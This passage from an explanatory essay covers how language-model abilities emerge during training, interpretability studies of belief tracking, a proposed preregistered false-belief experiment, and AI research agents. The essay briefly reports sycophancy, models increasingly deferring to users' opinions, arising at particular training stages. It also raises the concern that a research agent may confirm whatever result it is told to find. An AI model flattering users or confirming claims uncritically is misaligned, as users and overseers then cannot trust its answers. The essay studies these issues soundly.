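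This looks like memorising first and generalising later, but it may have a simpler explanation. Phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words, which could make them easier from the start. The delay isn't universal, because a sixth kind of grammar showed no lag, and the researchers dropped it for that reason.

Other abilities do appear abruptly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared Pythia models of five sizes, with ten seeds per size and 154 checkpoints per run. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence that had already appeared once in the prompt. When a model learned to do this, the probability it gave the right token rose sharply from a very low level between one checkpoint and the next. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned the task, but some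 of the smaller ones never did. The point at which they learned it varied randomly between runs, though larger models tended to learn it earlier.

At the same moment, several attention components stopped spreading their attention almost evenly and began to focus on particular earlier tokens. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 components from the first successful checkpoint into the one before it, which restored most of the missing performance. The earlier checkpoint could evidently already use the information once attention supplied it. Some recovery was to be expected, because the researchers had chosen the components that helped most on that prompt, but the result is still good evidence that the earlier checkpoint failed because it lacked these attention patterns. All the models had under a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple.

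A model's overall prediction error can fall smoothly even if the model learns thousands of small skills abruptly at different times. Its internal rules can also become more general after test scores level off. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared Pythia after 1 billion and 286 billion tokens using a crosscoder, a network that finds one shared set of features for several checkpoints. Features that responded to single words gave way to features for whole grammatical classes, even after accuracy had stopped rising.

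The timing of an ability may be partly random, but the order in which related abilities appear seems more stable. In *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026), models learned within 100 steps which verbs take an object, then distinctions between classes of verbs, and after 1,000 steps the links between distant words in relative clauses. The order was the same in every run. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) followed two sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on a task about labels in the prompt. Both could copy a repeated label at the first checkpoint examined. The last ability to appear was looking up a label by the class of item it belonged to. The 7-billion-parameter model could do this after 630 billion tokens, and the 1-billion-parameter model never learned to.

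Some sudden improvements come from a change in the training data. Near the end of pre-training, developers often switch to a smaller, carefully selected body of text. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that during this phase, the smaller OLMo-2's accuracy rose from 2% to 37% on addition and from 27% to 60% on easy science questions. The selected text probably contained more material like the tests. Anyone who plotted accuracy only against total training could mistake the effect of this switch for a threshold.

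### Controlling what a model reads

Checkpoints show when an ability appears, but not which experience produced it. Shah and colleagues make this point about comparisons with children, since a model may pass through the same stages as a child for different reasons. Better evidence would come from changing the training text or its order and seeing whether the stages change as predicted.

Biologists have long controlled what animals experience to study how it affects their development. In 1970 Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper reported raising kittens that saw only vertical or only horizontal stripes. Most of the cells they recorded in each kitten's visual cortex responded most strongly to lines close to the orientation it had seen. Researchers can control a language model's experience much more completely, because they can choose every word it is trained on, and they can repeat the training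 from many starting points.

Zhao and colleagues studied how models learn the rule for forming English questions. "The dog will bark" becomes "Will the dog bark?" From this example, a learner could conclude that the first auxiliary verb moves to the front, or that the main clause's auxiliary does. Only the second rule works for "The dog that can swim will bark", which becomes "Will the dog that can swim bark?" Every question in the training text fitted both rules.

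The researchers varied the other sentences. Some had a clause in the middle, like the one about the swimming dog, which encourages a learner to track sentence structure. Others had the clause at the end, which encourages the simpler rule. The researchers trained 80 small transformers on each mixture and tested them on questions where the rules give different answers.

When sentences of the first type made up 10% of the mixture, average accuracy jumped from near zero to about 80%. The average was misleading, because some models had learned the simple rule and scored about 0%, while others scored between 80% and 100%. Adding more sentences of the first type made models more likely to learn the right rule, but some learned the simple rule even when the training text had no sentences of the other type. The experiment shows that a model can learn how to form questions from sentences that aren't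 questions. It also shows why several models need to be trained on each mixture, since a single run could have supported either conclusion.

The order of training data can matter as well as its content. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) compared two models that received the same special training items early on. One received them mixed together, and the other received them in an order designed to establish one part of a recall mechanism before putting demands on another. Both then continued training on ordinary text. At 100 billion tokens, the model with the designed order still predicted mathematics and code better, but not web text.

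The main limitation is scale. Zhao and colleagues used synthetic English and networks of three to six layers, which will never solve the problems that make people wonder about cognition in Claude or GPT. If a small network fails without certain training data, a much larger one might still infer the rule from other text. Filtering a concept out also becomes harder as the corpus grows, because the filter can miss paraphrases. The proposed test of a model trained without any text about number bases faces the same difficulty.

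### What each stage of training adds

Training on text prediction alone produces much of what the earlier sections describe, including grammar, copying, the board records in Othello networks and, according to OpenAI, most of GPT-4's exam skills.

Assistant training may mostly make existing abilities easier to see. Zhao and colleagues took a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, replaced its last attention layer and output matrix with random numbers, and trained it further on news mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When the questions made up 5% of the text, most of the 80 runs scored close to zero, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they failed to answer in the required format. With 10% questions, the runs split into two groups, and with more than 20%, all of them scored around 25% or better. The experiment didn't involve assistant training, but assistants also have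 to learn formats, and learning one can raise a model's score sharply without changing its reasoning.

For some models, the effect of training on instructions can also depend on size. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment in which this training made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at around 100 billion. Another group soon got the benefit in smaller models of a different design, so the size needed is not fixed.

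*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) comes closest to a stage-by-stage history, although it tracks a habit rather than an ability. It scored how readily models defer to a user's opinion at different points in training. In OLMo-3 7B, the score rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps when text containing instructions was added in the later part of pre-training. K2-Horizon showed the behaviour from the first checkpoint. In Apertus 8B, the score stayed low through 15 trillion tokens, then rose from 0.10 to 0.27 when the developers began training on example answers. Because the same behaviour can begin at different stages in different models, evidence from one model is not enough to credit a training stage with producing an ability. The same caution applies to differences such as the words for failure in Claude's J-space, which were much more common after post-training.

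Much less is known about reinforcement learning. Keller and Eisenmann report that the written reasoning it encourages improves performance on logic and relational problems. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, links reinforcement learning to a shift from carrying out procedures to planning a strategy. But a model that already solves a problem once in a thousand attempts could become reliable without learning a new procedure, if training rewarded the successful attempts. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could give the model thousands of attempts before reinforcement learning and check whether any use the method it relies on afterwards.

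### Dating an ability

To study when an ability begins, researchers should choose one they already know how to test for inside the model. A good candidate is naming the capital of the state that contains an invented town, such as Velmora in Oregon, because researchers can test whether the model identifies the state as a middle step by replacing that state with another in the model's activations.

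Researchers would train an open model with at least ten seeds and save checkpoints through every stage, closely spaced wherever the data change. At each checkpoint they would measure the probability the model gives the right capital, in a format that even a base model can complete, and how often the swap succeeds. They would separately test whether the model knows the capitals and whether it can remember where the town is. They would have to locate the state step again at each checkpoint, because a mechanism can move. In *What Should Data Teach?*, the most important attention components changed while the mechanism formed, although the relation they computed stayed the same.

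If the swap began to work long before the answers improved, the model would have formed the step earlier, and something else, such as format or a competing shortcut, would have held the answers back. If the swap's success rate and the accuracy of the answers rose together within a few hundred training steps in every run, but at different times in different runs, the step itself would have formed abruptly. If the answers improved while the swap kept failing, the model would probably be using some other method.

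To find out which stage was responsible, the researchers would train three copies of the same checkpoint with equal compute. One would continue with ordinary text, another would learn from example answers, and the third would get reinforcement learning on different problems. If only the third copy developed a working state step, and this happened across seeds, that would be good evidence that reinforcement learning had produced it. If all three had the step but the third used it more often, reinforcement learning would have made an existing procedure more reliable.

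## How behavioural and internal evidence can be combined in one study

To find when an ability appears during training, researchers need to measure both the model's answers and the internal step that should produce them at every checkpoint. A claim about a finished model also needs both measurements. The claim that a model tracks another person's false belief is a good example, because psychologists have a standard test for it and researchers have recently traced how some models answer simple questions about beliefs.

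### Where each kind of evidence goes wrong alone

A high score can come from a trivial strategy. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) asked a 3-billion-parameter model what one character thinks another believes about an object's colour. The model was right 94% of the time when the text mentioned one colour, but only 28% of the time when it mentioned two. In the one-colour texts, it had probably been repeating the only colour mentioned.

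Internal evidence can be just as misleading. In the same project, researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter model sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." At the colour words, a linear probe perfectly distinguished colours that belonged to the belief from those that belonged to reality, which suggested that the model kept the two apart there. The researchers then found the small part of the activation that controlled answers about Anna's belief. Changing it also changed answers about the real cup, at roughly 90% of its usual strength. The activation contained the distinction, but the part that controlled the answer didn't depend on it.

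### How a model looks up a belief

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the mechanism. In one of its stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model must say what Carla believes the cup contains.

Llama 3 70B marks each character, container and drink by its order of appearance, so Carla, the cup and the coffee are each the second of their kind. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of the marks for Carla and the cup. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of the same marks reach the last position in the text, and attention finds the earlier position where they match. The attention that position $t$ pays to an earlier position $s$ is

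$$\alpha_{t \to s} \propto \exp\left(\frac{(W_Q\, r_t)\cdot(W_K\, r_s)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $r_t$ and $r_s$ are the residual streams at the two positions, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are matrices learned in training, and $d$ is the length of the vectors they produce. Matching marks make the product large, so most of the attention goes to "coffee". This first search brings back only the mark for "second drink". A second search then uses that mark to fetch the word itself. Prakash and colleagues call each search a lookback.

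The researchers' best evidence is an intervention with a surprising prediction. They wrote a second story in which Carla and her cup come first and the cup contains tea, then patched the activation at that story's last position into the original run. Patching after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", so by then the activation carried the word itself. Patching between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong in both stories. The activation at those layers evidently encoded "first drink", which was beer in the original story. The researchers tested 80 pairs of stories and found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5-14B.

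Another lookback handles sentences about who can see whom. The researchers could make the model treat one character as aware of what another had done by patching either the sentence about visibility at layers 10 to 23 or the words of the question after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, they had to patch both, as you would expect if the model was matching marks in the sentence with marks in the question.

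These stories are simpler than a false-belief test because each container is filled only once, so a character either knows what is in it or doesn't, and nobody believes anything false. The prompt also told the model that characters form beliefs only by acting or observing, so a sceptic could say that it was following instructions. When the stories had three characters, none of the three models consistently gave correct answers to questions that depended on who could see whom. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) similarly criticises earlier studies of stories in ordinary language for examining fixed facts and not how a model updates them after a change. Prakash and colleagues also found signs of the same mechanism in stories that include false beliefs, but they call this evidence preliminary.

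Steele and colleagues studied how a model chooses between a belief and the facts when the two conflict, and found that the choice depends on the activation at the end of the question. They ran the model on a text about someone's belief about a different object and colour, then copied a small part of that activation into a question that the model would otherwise have answered with the real colour. The model now always answered with the colour that the character in its own story believed the object to be, never the colour from the other text. The copied part seems to make the model answer from the character's point of view. Deleting it from ordinary runs of OLMo-2 7B cut accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, while deleting a random part of the same size had almost no effect.

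This mechanism doesn't seem to be specific to beliefs. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), a companion paper from the same group, found that a part of the activation that controls answers about one kind of context, such as a film or the past, also controls answers about others, including beliefs. Sahin and colleagues found something similar in Qwen2.5-14B with stories about a food truck that moves while Alice is away. Changing 22 attention components in the direction that distinguishes an outdated belief from a current one moved the model's preference towards the old location by 20.9 points on its scale of token scores. A direction derived from outdated photographs moved it by 23.2 points, and one derived from Python programs, in which a copied list keeps its old values, moved it by 15.6.

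### A full test of false-belief tracking

A combined study could use these experiments' findings and fix most of their weaknesses. Before collecting any data, the researchers would publish their predictions, the layers they intend to change and the results that would count as failure. Psychologists call this preregistration, and it removes the suspicion that the researchers tried many interventions and reported only the ones that worked. Steele and colleagues did a little of this when they decided, before testing two further model families, that using the wrong point of view should produce less than 30% of the normal effect.

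A program would then write new stories, independently varying which place the text mentions first, which it mentions last and whether the character sees the move. The prompt would contain no rules about how beliefs form. A model could not succeed by recalling a published story, repeating the most recent place or following rules in the prompt, though it might still have learned the general plot of such stories.

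People would read the same stories as the models, so that researchers could tell a model's failure from a badly written item. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 open-weight models with 613 people on 192 short passages. The people got 82.7% right, so expecting 100% from a model would be unfair. The best models got 74.5%, and the average was 56.4%. Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief when the last sentence began "John thinks" than when it began "John looks for". Comparing only total scores would miss such similarities, so the researchers should compare answers item by item.

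The researchers would next use half of the stories to find the part of the activation that controls whether the model answers from the character's point of view. Such a search can find a part that the model doesn't normally use, so they would use the other half to test an intervention for which the rival explanations predict different results.

Suppose a story mentions a shelf, a drawer and a tin, in that order. Nadia puts a key in the drawer and then watches Omar move it to the tin. The model should answer "tin" when asked where Nadia thinks the key is. In another story, the places are a basket, a trunk and a crate. Lena puts a scarf in the basket and leaves, and Yusuf moves it to the trunk. The correct answer about Lena is "basket". The researchers would copy the state they had found from Lena's story into Nadia's.

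| What the copied state holds | Predicted answer about Nadia |
|---|---|
| The answer word | Basket |
| The answer's position in the list of places | Shelf |
| That the character missed the move | Drawer |
| Nothing the model uses | Tin |

Prakash and colleagues' results suggest that copying from later layers might produce "shelf", because by then the model has turned the answer into a position. The researchers would therefore predict "drawer" only for an earlier range of layers, which they would choose using separate stories.

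A state that represented only the familiar false-belief plot could also produce the answer "drawer". To rule this out, the researchers would include some stories in which Nadia and Pavel both watch the move, and would change only the state that represents what Nadia saw. The model should then answer "drawer" for Nadia but still answer "tin" for Pavel and for the key's real location. It should also predict that Nadia will be surprised when she opens the drawer. If the answer about Pavel changed too, the model would be representing the type of story rather than each person's belief.

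Any large change to an activation can disturb an answer, so each intervention needs a control of the same size. Sahin and colleagues compared their directions with random ones of equal length. When they applied the right directions to the wrong components, the effect stayed within one point, whereas the real intervention had an effect of about 20 points. The researchers should also delete the state from ordinary runs and check that the model gets worse at questions about beliefs.

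The researchers could test whether the mechanism depends on one plot by using other kinds of stories. Nadia might be misled by a wrong label, or by a letter that arrived before the key was moved. The researchers would use the state they had already found rather than search for a new one. This could well fail, because when Prakash and colleagues moved to a different set of stories, Llama 3 70B went through similar steps in similar layers but stored the information in different parts of its activations. If that happened here, the researchers could claim only that the model uses the same kind of procedure for different stories, not that it has one general representation of belief. Repeating the study in a second model family would rule out an accident of one model's training.

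All this would probably not rule out one sceptical explanation, that the model has only a general way of handling outdated information. In people, a brain region called the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. To find anything comparable in a model, researchers would have to identify a component whose removal harms the model's answers to questions about beliefs but not to equally difficult questions about photographs. A general mechanism would still count as cognition in the working sense, but calling it a specialised faculty for understanding minds would be misleading.

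The study also leaves open whether a model uses such representations when nobody asks about beliefs. Van Duijn and colleagues propose intervening while models play Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. If researchers changed what a model represents its partner as knowing, the model's hints should change accordingly. Van Duijn and colleagues know of nobody who has done this.

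### Who could run it

The amount of the study that outsiders can do depends on what a developer releases.

| What outsiders have | Examples | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | Give the stories to the model and compare its answers with people's |
| Weights | Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen 3.6 27B | Also locate and change internal states |
| Weights, training text and checkpoints | OLMo-3, Pythia | Also search for similar stories in the training text and trace when the mechanism formed |

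The most capable models of late 2026 are closed, so outsiders can examine the best performers least. Models with open training data also lag behind those with only open weights, at least on the stories Prakash and colleagues used. Llama 3 70B got 95% right on stories without sentences about visibility and 92% on stories with them, while OLMo-2 32B, the best model with open training data in their comparison, got 81% and 68%. Newer models may have narrowed this gap, but researchers often have to choose between a model that does a task well and one whose training history they can check.

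Companies also withdraw closed models, including the OpenAI model that Trott and colleagues used in an earlier false-belief study. A sensible study would give the stories to closed, open-weight and fully open models, run the interventions on at least two open-weight families, and trace the training of one fully open model. A developer could run the same interventions on its closed model while outsiders kept the test stories secret until the code was final. This wouldn't be as good as open access, but it would keep the developer from fitting the analysis to the test.

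### Letting the critics help design it

Preregistration doesn't help much if critics think the researchers chose an easy test. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design an experiment together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean.

The best-known example in consciousness science compared global workspace theory with integrated information theory, which attributes consciousness to the way a system's parts affect one another. Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions, and laboratories that weren't committed to either collected the data. The group, the Cogitate Consortium, recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images, and published the main results in *Nature* in 2025. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as an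 image was visible, but the researchers didn't find this. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when the image disappeared, which was mostly missing.

Neither side gave up its theory, but the project identified specific failed predictions that both sides have to explain, which years of separate experiments had not done. It also suggests that collaborators should agree beforehand on how much each failed prediction would count against a theory. Otherwise, supporters can decide afterwards that the prediction was never central.

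The same approach would suit the dispute over theory of mind in language models. Kosinski and Ullman, for example, could agree on the stories, the four predicted answers about Nadia's key and the success rate that would count as tracking a belief. An independent group would run the experiment. Before it began, Ullman's side would have to say whether success at every step would persuade it, or whether the model would also have to treat beliefs differently from photographs. Kosinski's side would have to say which failure would make it withdraw its claim.

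### AI systems that do the research

A study like this takes a lot of routine work, and AI systems can already do much of it. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) describes a system that studies how AI models work. One agent proposes hypotheses using a database of 13,000 studies, another writes and runs experiments, and a third checks whether the results hold up with other methods, data or models. If the results don't hold up, a fourth agent sends the project back for revision, with advice from a separate AI reviewer.

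In one project, Mechanist looked for the attention components that separate beliefs from facts. A model reads that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, then has to answer either what James believes or where the final really is. In Pythia-1B, switching off one component cut accuracy on the belief from 86% to 34%, but accuracy on the fact stayed at 71%. Switching off a different group cut accuracy on the fact from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on the belief to 100%. Switching off random components had little effect, and Mechanist found similar components in OLMo. It also traced the components through Pythia's checkpoints. After 2,000 training steps, the model could report the belief well, but its ability to stick to the fact developed later and more gradually.

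The separation is convincing, but its interpretation is less convincing because the model can answer the question about James by copying "Los Angeles" from the prompt. The ability that appeared early may therefore have been copying. The stories about Nadia would avoid this problem because the model has to work out her belief from what she saw.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether Mechanist can reproduce published research. They gave it the main claims of 16 papers on the inner workings of AI models, without access to the papers or their code, and it had to design and run its own experiments. Three human experts scored the work on four criteria:

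| Criterion | Mechanist's score |
|---|---|
| Use of data | 87.2% |
| Design of the experiment | 83.3% |
| Carrying it out | 92.2% |
| Analysis of the results | 86.5% |

These scores were about 9 to 13 percentage points higher than those of Claude Code, a general coding agent, and 31 to 38 points higher than those of AI Scientist, an earlier research system. Two AI judges also ranked Mechanist first, but with smaller gaps. Wang and colleagues suggest that the human experts were better at noticing subtle methodological errors. If so, AI judges cannot yet fully replace expert reviewers.

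The test has a more serious limitation, because Mechanist was told which result it was supposed to find. A system that tends to confirm whatever it is told could do well when most of the claims are true. The underlying model may also have been trained on some of the papers. A harder test would mix real claims with equally plausible false ones and measure how often the system rejects each kind. Wang and colleagues recommend that people continue to set the goals and the criteria for success. In the false-belief study, people should also withhold the final stories from the system until it has committed to a prediction.
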